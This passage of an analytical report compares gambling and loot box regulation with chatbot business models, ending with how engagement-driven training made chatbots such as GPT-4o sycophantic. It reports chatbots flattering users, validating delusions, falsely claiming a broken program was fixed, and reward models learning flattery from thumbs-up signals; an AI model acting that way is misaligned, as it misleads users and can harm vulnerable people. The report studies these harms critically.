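If all five big spenders are in trouble, the cap makes financial sense only if each of them would otherwise cost the company more than $300 a month in refunds, lawsuits or bad publicity. If only two are in trouble, that threshold rises to $750, because the cap also reduces revenue from three people who can afford their spending. Capping only the two in trouble would lose the company $600 a month, or 24% of its revenue. Checking what customers can afford is therefore cheaper than a universal cap, though more intrusive.

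The subscription service looks safe here only because the harm considered is overspending. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot all night and misses work pays the same $20 as other subscribers, so a spending cap would not help.

### What happened when regulators imposed limits

In October 2021, Britain required online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin, banned features that let players speed up or automate their play, and stopped games from celebrating losses as wins. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before the rules with the six months after, using data from a sample of companies:

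| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Accounts losing more than £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |

Play became slightly less intense, but slots also became more popular, so the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of either change came from the rules. The Commission notes that many people already played more slowly than the new limit, which would make any effect smaller. It found no sign that players had moved to illegal sites, and it could not assess whether fewer people had gambling problems.

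Britain went further in 2025, limiting stakes on online slots to £5 a spin from April and to £2 for adults under 25 from May. Slots revenue still grew, reaching £773 million in the first three months of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026*, which summarizes the Commission's data. Sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%. That fall may be partly due to a change in measurement, because Focus Gaming News' *New UK data shows record online slots yield* reported, for an earlier quarter, that a couple of companies had changed how they measured session length.

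This growth does not show that a spending cap would have little effect on revenue, because a stake limit restricts the size of each bet but not the total a player can bet. At £5 a spin and 2.5 seconds per spin, a player could still bet £7,200 in an hour, and would lose £360 on average if the game kept 5% of stakes. The limit also affected few bets, since only 3.3% of stakes in the Gambling Commission's earlier sample were above £2. Revenue might have grown faster without the limit. The Commission expects early findings from a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

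Limits on total losses would test the invented example better. Britain will require them, along with time limits, on some new gaming machines from June 2027, but existing machines are exempt (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). Germany, by contrast, raised its stake limit for online slots in July 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Germany raises online slot stake limits, operators to track player behaviours*).

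### How far generative AI resembles a slot machine

A person who asks an AI service for an image or a story can't be sure how good the result will be. If it disappoints, they can press a regenerate button to get another version, which may be much better. Regenerating resembles a variable reward, most closely when every attempt uses up a paid credit.

Suppose an image costs 10 cents and one in four is good enough to keep. A user then pays an average of 40 cents per usable image. If the provider improves its model so that half the images are good, that falls to 20 cents. Unless the user wants more images or the provider raises its price, the better model halves the provider's income from that user. A provider that charges a flat fee gains from the improvement, because each failed attempt uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. Competition limits the per-image provider's incentive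 to leave its model as it is. A rival whose images were good half the time could charge 15 cents each and still be cheaper per usable image.

The biggest difference between an image generator and a slot machine is that the image generator pays out no money. A gambler who has lost $300 can hope to win it back on the next spin, and may go into debt trying. Generating another image can't recover $300 spent on images. People also tend to stop once they have the picture they wanted, whereas a gambler can put a win back into the machine. Many AI outputs are also useful. A person who regenerates a cover letter three times may end up with a better letter.

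Near misses also differ, because a picture that is perfect except for a sixth finger can show the user what to change in the request, so trying again is often sensible. Losses presented as wins have a closer equivalent, because a chatbot may cheerfully report that it has fixed a program that still crashes. The user finds out when they run the program, but someone who receives mistaken praise for a business plan may not find out for months.

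Gambling is therefore a fairly good comparison for paid image credits and open-ended entertainment, but a poor one for most practical work. It is a closer match for companion apps that sell random draws of cards and for loot boxes in video games.

### What people who feel addicted to chatbots report

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behavior, 32% described conflict with work or other activities, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Among 28 entries about trying to break the habit, 13 described attempts that had helped and 15 described attempts that hadn't.

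The most common type of addiction, with 125 entries, involved roleplay in invented worlds. Another 86 entries described emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 described compulsively asking questions.

The appeal these people described seems unlike that of a slot machine, which mostly withholds what the player wants. Shen and colleagues describe an "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. In the roleplay entries where users blamed a design feature, 46% cited customization and 35% cited the limitless supply of material. In the attachment entries, the most common complaint was that the chatbot was too agreeable, at 35%. The researchers did not include unpredictable replies among the nine features they recorded, although one user blamed the variety of new responses.

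This counts somewhat against the slot machine comparison, but people are poor judges of what keeps them using a product. The gamblers in the Nottingham Trent experiment felt in control while their self-control worsened. Chatbot users could likewise respond to unpredictability without noticing it. An experiment that varied the consistency of replies would be a much better test.

The researchers searched for people who were already discussing chatbot addiction, so the entries can't show how common it is. The entries also can't show that chatbots caused the problems. Among roleplay entries that mentioned a personal background factor, about half mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it disrupts daily life. Some of these people had struggled with it long before they tried a chatbot. The researchers also relied on users' own accounts and did not diagnose anyone.

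Shen and colleagues did not compare paying users with free ones or record how much anyone spent, so their study can't show whether people who lose control of their chatbot use are especially profitable, as people who lose control of their gambling are. A provider could find out by asking a sample of its users about loss of control and matching their answers to what they pay and the computing costs of serving them.

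## What loot box rules changed, and how well firms complied

A loot box is a paid video game item whose contents, like a slot machine's payout, depend on chance. A $2 pack of cards, for example, may or may not contain a rare one. Gacha is the Japanese name for this kind of random draw, often for characters or cards of varying rarity. Governments and trade bodies have tried rules ranging from warning labels to bans. Some of these rules threaten far more revenue than others, so comparing them is a way to check whether companies resist a rule more when it costs them more.

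The low price of each draw hides what a particular item costs. Suppose a character appears in 1% of draws and each draw costs $2. A player who keeps drawing until the character appears will spend $200 on average. But 37% of players still won't have it after 100 draws, and about one in ten will spend $460 or more. Players often pay with an in-app currency such as gems, which makes their spending harder to track.

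Gambling laws rarely cover loot boxes. *Still failing to disclose loot box presence* (Xiao, Deery and colleagues, 2025) explains that these laws usually apply only when the prize is worth real money, and most loot box prizes aren't. Children can therefore buy loot boxes in most countries.

### The link with problem gambling

Players with more severe gambling problems tend to spend more on loot boxes. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found a modest link. Problem gambling severity and loot box spending shared about 5% of their variation (η² = 0.054), a correlation of roughly 0.23. For spending on other items bought with real money, the shared variation was only 0.4%. Both kinds of purchase belong to the same revenue model, so the random contents seem to matter more than in-app purchases as such.

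People who volunteer for a study of loot boxes may have unusual experiences with them, so Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about. They found a link between loot box spending and problem gambling of almost the same size as in earlier research (η² = 0.051). Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, also found the gambling link among 2,728 players, but people who spent more did not report worse mental wellbeing. This counts against the idea that loot boxes make the typical buyer miserable, although an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

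Researchers disagree about what the correlation means. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs* gives the two main explanations. Loot boxes may cause gambling problems, or people who already have such problems may find loot boxes especially attractive. A one-time survey can't distinguish between them. Under the second explanation, loot boxes create no new problem gamblers, but companies still earn more from people who struggle to control their spending.

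*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending in *Heroes of the Storm* before and after its maker removed loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterward, and the drop was larger for people with more severe problems. This is evidence against the explanation that problem gamblers simply overspend on everything in games. But the drop was no longer statistically significant in one analysis that corrected for the number of tests, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes to the game or show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems.

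Game companies depend on a small share of their players. Ilkka Paananen, the chief executive of the mobile game company Supercell, has said that around 95% of its monthly players pay nothing, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). About one player in 20 therefore provides all of Supercell's income from purchases each month. The invented app described earlier, with 1,000 users, had the same share of payers, and five people brought in 82% of its revenue. But the share of payers would be the same if they all spent equal amounts, so Paananen's figure isn't evidence of how much Supercell relies on its heaviest spenders.

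### What each rule asks companies to give up

Rating bodies such as PEGI in Europe and the ESRB in North America have used labels to warn buyers that a game contains random paid items. Such a label reduces a company's sales only if it puts buyers off. A higher age rating can reduce sales more, because some parents follow the ratings. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), PEGI has rated games that sell random items 16 or higher since June 2026, which raised the rating of *EA Sports FC* from 3.

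Disclosing odds costs a company the sales it would have made to players who didn't know how poor their chances were. Mainland China was the first to require disclosure by law, and Taiwan and South Korea followed. Taiwan's rule is unusually precise. Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026), in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations*, explain that companies there must give a percentage for each individual item. Knowing there is a 10% chance of a "legendary" card is little help to a player who wants a specific one that makes up a hundredth of the legendary cards, because the chance of getting it is only 0.1%. Companies must also warn players that paying does not guarantee any specific item.

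Japan leaves odds disclosure to industry guidelines but bans compu gacha (short for "complete gacha"), in which a player who collects a full set of random items wins an extremely rare reward. If a set has 10 equally common cards, a player needs on average six or seven draws to get the first five, but about 29 to get all 10, including 10 draws for the last card alone. Early progress therefore makes the set look much cheaper to complete than it is. *Far from Perfect Compliance* (Xiong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan prohibits the design because it is deceptive and because of concerns about children and gambling. The ban costs companies little if they can replace compu gacha with an ordinary draw.

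The UK government chose to rely on the games industry's own rules for loot boxes. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles that took effect on July 18, 2024. They require companies to say that a game has loot boxes and to disclose the odds. They also bar companies from selling loot boxes to under-18s without a parent's consent. This is probably the most expensive rule to follow, because companies would lose every sale to a child whose parents refuse.

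Belgium demanded the most of companies, which had to give up all their loot box revenue in the country to comply. Xiao's *Breaking Ban* describes how the Belgian Gaming Commission decided that loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed an EU-wide partial ban on loot boxes. Its Digital Fairness Act would bar companies from selling under-18s loot boxes or items that help a player win or progress. In-app currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to disclose the odds, show prices in real money and let players switch loot boxes off. Regulators could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the largest cases. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal covers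 any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based.

The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text and decide which games count as aimed at minors. The industry reads the draft as covering every game rated below PEGI 18. Petrov points out that PEGI's new rule rates games with loot boxes 16 or above, so under the industry's reading a publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes.

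### How many companies complied

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, and his colleagues. They usually take the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country, play each one for an hour from a new account, and record the loot boxes and odds they find.

In China, *Gaming the system* (2021) found loot boxes in 91 of 100 games, and 95.6% of those games disclosed at least some odds. But only 5.5% automatically displayed the odds on the page where players buy the loot box. Other companies put them in less obvious places, including their own websites. In the UK, where disclosure was voluntary in practice, *What are the odds* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2021) found a disclosure rate of 64.0%, and only 6.7% of games made the odds reasonably prominent.

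Later studies applied a stricter standard by checking whether a game disclosed the odds for every loot box the researchers found. The table gives both rates as a share of games with loot boxes. The figures for mainland China and South Korea come from *Compliance of Gacha Probability Disclosure Regulations* (Xiong, Huang and Yang, 2026).

| Place | Source of the duty | Disclosed some odds | Disclosed all odds |
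|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Law | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| Japan | Industry guidelines | 90.1% | 41.8% |
| Taiwan | Law | 89.2% | 36.6% |
| South Korea | Law | 84.4% | No figure |
| UK | Industry guidelines | 59% | 8.6% to 13.3% |

China's place near the bottom of the last column may not mean that its companies are more secretive, because a game with more loot boxes has more chances to omit the odds for one. If a company discloses the odds for each loot box 80% of the time, independently, a game with four loot boxes discloses them all 41% of the time, and a game with ten does so 11% of the time. The first column is therefore better for judging whether companies respond to a rule at all, and the second for judging whether a player can rely on finding the odds.

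*Assessing compliance with UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) provides the best evidence on the UK rules. Xiao and Lund checked the same 100 games before and after the rules took effect. No game with loot boxes asked for a parent's explicit consent before allowing under-18s to make purchases. Only 23.5% disclosed that they had loot boxes, always in places that were hard to see or reach. The researchers sent evidence of the violations to Ukie and Apple and asked them to remove games that did not improve, but months later every game that had broken the rules was still breaking them.

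In Taiwan, Huang and colleagues found the required warning in only 22 of 93 games, and four of those put it somewhere the rules do not accept. The companies behind another 21 games had copied the rule into their terms and conditions but displayed no warning. The researchers conclude that these companies knew about the duty. A lawyer may have pasted in the text without telling the game's designers, but the company still had the information.

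Belgium's ban seems to have had almost no effect on popular iPhone games. Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, found that 82% of the 100 highest-grossing games in Belgium still sold loot boxes. Xiao, Deery and colleagues report about the same share for popular mobile games in general. In Japan, by contrast, Xiong, Xiao and colleagues suspected only four of the top 100 games of containing compu gacha.

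Firms also complied poorly with age-rating label rules. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71% of popular Google Play games with loot boxes lacked the required label.

These researchers openly favor stricter laws, so their methods deserve scrutiny. In *Self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes*, a peer review of the UK study, Dienes (2025) found that the researchers had followed the plan they published in advance, but asked them to tone down phrases such as "compliance is abysmal". The teams behind the Taiwan and Japan studies also published their recordings or screenshots, so readers can check their judgments. An earlier study by Sato and colleagues reported that 100% of games in Japan showed their odds, compared with 93% in China and about half in Europe and the United States. Xiong, Xiao and colleagues dispute that study's account of how complete Japanese disclosure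 is, but both groups found much more disclosure in East Asia than in the West.

### Whether the cost of a rule explains compliance

The UK study comes closest to a fair test of how cost affects compliance, because a trade body gave the same companies three duties at once and enforced none of them. Only about a quarter of games met even the cheapest duty, disclosing that they had loot boxes. Roughly a tenth disclosed all the odds, and none asked for parental consent. Compliance was lowest for the duty that probably threatened the most revenue, which fits the revenue argument. However, asking for consent also requires a company to find out who is a child, which is much harder than adding a line of text.

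Taiwan's results fit the revenue argument less well. Companies can comply with the rule there by posting a warning on their website, which would hardly reduce sales, but far fewer games displayed the warning than disclosed some odds. One likely reason is that several countries expect companies to disclose odds, whereas only Taiwan requires this warning. A company that releases nearly the same game everywhere may follow the rules that many countries share and overlook a local one.

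Clearly worded rules seem to affect how companies disclose odds more than whether they disclose them. In Taiwan, 83 of 93 games disclosed some odds, and 69 of those gave a percentage for each item, as required, for at least one loot box. Only 23 of the 93 did so for every loot box. It can also be unclear which mechanics the rules cover. In *Gossip Harbor*, one of the Japanese games under suspicion, players spend stamina, which they can buy more of, to get random packs of cards. A company could plausibly argue that this is too far removed from a paid draw to count.

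Enforcement has a clearer effect, but seemingly only on the companies it reaches. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority requires ads to say when a game has loot boxes, and it upheld four complaints against companies whose ads did not. In a preliminary count, Xiao, Deery and colleagues found that compliance rose only from 7% of ads in 2023 to 10.5% in 2024. Of the 65 ads that complied, 64 came from companies that the regulator or the press had already criticized by name.

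App stores can reach many more companies at once. *Incomplete Compliance*, a fuller account of the Japanese study, credits app store changes with leading many companies to disclose that their games had loot boxes. In Taiwan, 69% of the top iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed this on Apple's store, but only 45% did so on Google's. The companies and games were the same, and a short notice should reduce sales by a similar amount on either store, so the cost of the rule can't easily explain the gap.

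A law alone does not ensure compliance. Companies in Japan disclosed some odds slightly more often under industry guidelines than companies in South Korea did under a law. South Korea has since strengthened its rules. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies there have faced corrective orders and punitive damages since August 2025, and the country's Fair Trade Commission has fined companies for misstating odds. The commission treats false odds as a dark pattern, an interface that steers users toward choices that benefit the designer at the users' expense.

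How much the cost of a rule affects compliance probably depends on how likely a penalty is. Suppose a game earns $1 million a year from loot boxes in one country. Disclosing the odds would reduce that by 5%, or $50,000, while obeying a ban would eliminate it. If breaking either rule carries a 10% yearly chance of a $2 million fine, the expected fine is $200,000 a year, so a company that cared only about profit would disclose the odds and ignore the ban. With no chance of a fine it would ignore both rules, and with a 60% chance it would obey both. The UK guidelines and the Belgian ban both seem to have carried little chance of a fine, so the cost of complying would have made little difference.

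Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix obeyed the Belgian ban and stopped selling loot boxes there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. Several of these companies also sell games outright, so they could give up loot boxes in one small country without losing most of their income, whereas many top iPhone games are free and depend on in-app purchases. This difference fits the argument that revenue models affect compliance, but the companies that obeyed are also large and well known, so they are easier to prosecute and have more of a reputation to protect.

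Revenue more obviously influences which rules companies fight. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), two European trade bodies warn that the Digital Fairness Act would be "game over for the European games industry". In the same statement they praise age ratings, parental controls and spending tools, which threaten much less income. Paananen argues that making it harder for the paying minority to spend would mean fewer free games for everyone. That could be true, since non-paying players do benefit from paying ones, but it also means that his company's free games depend on the spending the Commission wants to restrict. The opposition may also be strong because the fines are large, since companies have little reason to campaign against a rule they can safely ignore.

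### Whether disclosing odds changed spending

The compliance studies recorded what companies displayed but did not measure what players spent, so even perfect compliance would not show that disclosure protects players. Xiao and Park (2025) argue in *Better than Industry Self-Regulation* that governments may reasonably adopt such rules before anyone has shown that they work, but should then require companies to supply the data needed to find out.

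Disclosing the odds may have only a small effect on spending. A player who never opens the page with the odds can't respond to them, and in China only 5.5% of games show them directly to the buyer. A player who reads "1%" may wrongly assume that 100 draws guarantee the item. Players who had expected worse odds may even spend more.

Disclosure has not led companies to abandon loot boxes. In China, 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games had them in the 2021 study, and 97 did in the figures published in 2026. If disclosing the odds had driven away most buyers, companies would probably have switched to selling items at a fixed price. Spending could still have fallen modestly overall, and it could have fallen sharply among the players most at risk.

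The evidence for removing loot boxes is more direct. Problem gamblers spent less after *Heroes of the Storm* dropped them, but that was one company's decision about one game. Belgium's ban could have tested removal across a whole country, but most companies kept selling them.

### What carries over to AI services

Companion apps that sell random draws of cards are selling loot boxes under another name, and the EU proposal could apply to them. Charging a credit to regenerate an image is a less obvious case, because nobody sets the odds that the user will like the result.

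Most chatbot harms have no odds that a provider could disclose. A game company sets the chance of getting each item and can print it next to the price, but a chatbot provider can't tell a user the chance that the next reply will flatter them into a bad decision. Violations would also be harder to prove. Xiao and Lund needed only an hour of play and some screenshots per game to document violations, and the companies still did nothing. Showing that a chatbot makes people dependent could take months and would probably require the provider's own data.

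The proposed off switch for adults is easier to apply. According to Petrov, it would cover notifications that users did not trigger and streaks that reward daily use, both of which a companion app could have. Switching off a companion's affection would be much harder because the app sells that affection.

In the UK, none of the games with loot boxes kept their trade body's public promise on parental consent. Companion apps may also break promises to protect children, so a regulator that wants to know whether an app keeps minors out of sexual conversations should open test accounts and check.

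Enforcement may be easier for the largest chatbots, because so few companies provide them that a regulator could examine each one. Companion apps and image generators are more like mobile games, with many small providers, some of them abroad. Before blaming weak safeguards in these apps on the revenue model, a researcher should check whether anyone has ever punished a provider for lacking them. If nobody has, apps funded by flat subscriptions may have equally weak safeguards.

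## Engagement as a training target for chatbots

A chatbot's habits come largely from training, unlike the odds of a loot box, which a company sets directly. A company that trains a chatbot to hold people's attention can end up with one that flatters them, even if no one decided that it should. This makes it harder to tell whether the company is tolerating a harm or has failed to notice it.

### How a business measure enters a model

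A company that wants more engagement can train for it in five steps:

1. It logs what users do after each reply, such as answering it, asking for a different version or leaving.
2. It uses the logs to train a reward model, which is a second model that scores replies. Here the score is a prediction of what the user will do.
3. It has the chatbot write several replies and shows the user the one with the highest score, or it adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more common.
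4. It runs an A/B test of the new version against the current one.
5. It releases the version that did better and starts logging again.

The simplest reward model of this kind predicts whether the user will continue the conversation. For each logged reply, it gives a probability *p* that the user sent another message. The log supplies the true outcome *s*, which is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

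loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

If *p* is the predicted probability that the user continues, the loss is −log *p* when the user continues and −log(1 − *p*) when the user leaves. A prediction of 90% therefore gives a loss of 0.11 when the user continues and 2.30 when the user leaves. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often users continue.

The formula doesn't account for why the user continued. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The reward model estimates a 71% chance that she will respond if the chatbot agrees that the sister was unfair, and a 55% chance if it suggests calling the sister to apologize, so the company's system picks the first reply. If she had seen the second reply, closed the app and called her sister, the log would have recorded a failure.

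A/B testing can push a chatbot in the same direction even if nobody trains it on user behavior. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the test to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a change to the model is kept only if it improves the objective. A company that releases only the versions that retain users is selecting for retention, even if its engineers were trying to improve something else. A/B testing has a much weaker effect per release than training, because a test of five versions can only pick one of them, while training can adjust a model millions of times. The effect can still add up over many releases.

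### Chai's early experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed to be friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of how the company trained for engagement. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is primitive by 2026 standards. The researchers trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

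The researchers then trained a small reward model on logged conversations. In the standard setup, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message and the app showed the highest-scoring one. Choosing among 16 replies lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but Chai kept to four because doubling the number of replies doubled the computing cost.

Each tenfold increase in the number of logged replies used for training added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice as much as a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model. A company with a big audience can therefore train for engagement more effectively than a small rival.

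Chai's best results were conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, both compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. The two gains seem to come from different tests. In a 30-day experiment on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
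|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Using a reward model to avoid replies that users would reject hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as using one that predicted whether users would continue the conversation. A company that earns money from every ad view might prefer the model that predicts continuation, while one that sells monthly subscriptions should prefer the model that predicts rejection. A company's source of revenue could therefore affect what it trains its reward model to predict, and so how it trains its chatbot.

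Chai's testing process worked against that choice. Measuring conversation length took about 12 hours, while measuring retention took 30 days and at least 10,000 new users per group. The company normally ran the retention test only on versions that had beaten the previous best for conversation length. A version that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would probably have failed the conversation-length test, so Chai could have missed most of that version's benefit to retention. This illustrates the earlier objection that staff pursue the measure they can get quickly, even when the company's income depends on another.

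The researchers judged their chatbots by conversation length, retention, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. None of these measures would show whether a user was losing sleep because of the app.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers' stated goal is to increase both the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is the average amount of use among people who use them at all.

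Meta released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024 and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta also used engagement to make technical decisions. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement learning method after a test showed that the new method raised breadth by 1.5%.

The same average gain in depth can result from very different changes in use. Suppose 40 people send 10 messages each in a week. If two of them start sending 50 messages and the other 38 change nothing, the average rises from 10 to 12, or by 20%, which is about the size of Meta's largest gain. The average would rise just as much if everyone sent two more messages, which would be much less worrying.

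Meta's main training signal came from people it paid to compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. It also tried to predict five things that users did:

- continuing the conversation within 10 minutes
- giving a thumbs-up
- giving a thumbs-down
- reacting with a "love" emoji
- writing feedback

Meta used only the first two, and only to help choose which replies to include in its training examples. It did not use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could earn high scores without giving better replies. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They also seldom gave one to a clarifying question, which favored long answers over useful questions.

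The company also had a commercial reason for this caution. Before the release of version 12, a reward model scored the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, but after the release breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on a flawed score, and afterward they treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning. A company that wants engagement therefore has some reason to avoid crude flattery, but a seven-day test can only detect flattery that users tire of within a week.

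Most of the safety measures Meta reports are filters. Automated classifiers check characters when users create or change them, and check prompts and replies during conversations. Meta rejects a character that fails any required rule and sends unclear cases to human reviewers. Before release, a new model must pass automated tests and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Meta also filters unsafe and identifying material out of its training data.

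These measures address a different problem from dependence. A filter can stop a reply that explains how to self-harm, but it would probably miss someone who is giving up friends over the course of thousands of harmless messages. The paper's main text gives no figures for dependence or wellbeing. It does report that wrongful refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and that preachy replies became about 31% less common. Both changes probably made the characters more pleasant, but these figures can't show whether the chatbot also became less willing to challenge a user who needed it.

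### The GPT-4o case

GPT-4o became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal story that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Early versions were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people liked them much more. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on users' preferences could make the model unsafe.

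By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports how the team chose an update to GPT-4o, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates, picked a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. Users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily.

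The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On April 27, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

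OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests and the A/B results looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call", and promised to block future releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

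Whether this was a tolerated harm depends on what the company knew. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI knew about the problem, although those who approved the release may not have understood how serious it was. OpenAI could also have built a test for sycophancy earlier, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

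After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged was also too sycophantic. An older version was available, but restoring it would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knowingly kept a flattering model as the default for hundreds of millions of people. It could argue that the improvements did users more good than the flattery did harm, and it was also putting more staff on the problem. But the improvements also helped it compete, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which reason mattered more.

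Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT during these months. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o and found that it detected mental health problems better but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. After another update in October, OpenAI said that replies falling short of its mental health guidelines had dropped by 65%.

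Many users disliked the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some had lost a tool they relied on for work, while others felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that the company was facing its strongest competition ever. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

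In December, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", according to the Journal story that Low reposted. This was the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety testing. Altman's memo is good evidence that pressure for engagement continued after the scandal, but much weaker evidence that later models became more flattering, because the same data can have different effects when a company also trains and tests against sycophancy.

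OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. Fans of the model complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, had guardrails that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI said that these users' feedback had shaped its newer models, which let people make some choices the company had previously made for everyone, including whether the chatbot has a friendly style and how warm and enthusiastic it is.

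### Engagement without advertising

ChatGPT carried no ads during the sycophancy episode or when OpenAI set its 5% goal. In his December 2025 memo, Altman delayed the company's advertising plans so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). A company can therefore pursue engagement, and produce a sycophantic chatbot as a result, without selling ads.

OpenAI's consumer income at the time came from subscriptions, and both upgrades and renewals depend on people coming back. OpenAI also faced pressure from investors, because it needed billions of dollars from them and a growing audience helped justify its valuation. This fits the earlier point that a young company may pursue growth whatever it eventually plans to sell.

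The GPT-4o case rules out only the idea that OpenAI was maximizing income from existing ads. Someone who sees advertising as the main problem could still argue that OpenAI was already planning to sell ads, and that a bigger daily audience would be worth more to future advertisers. The case also doesn't show that ads make no difference, because a company might push harder for engagement once each visit brings in money.

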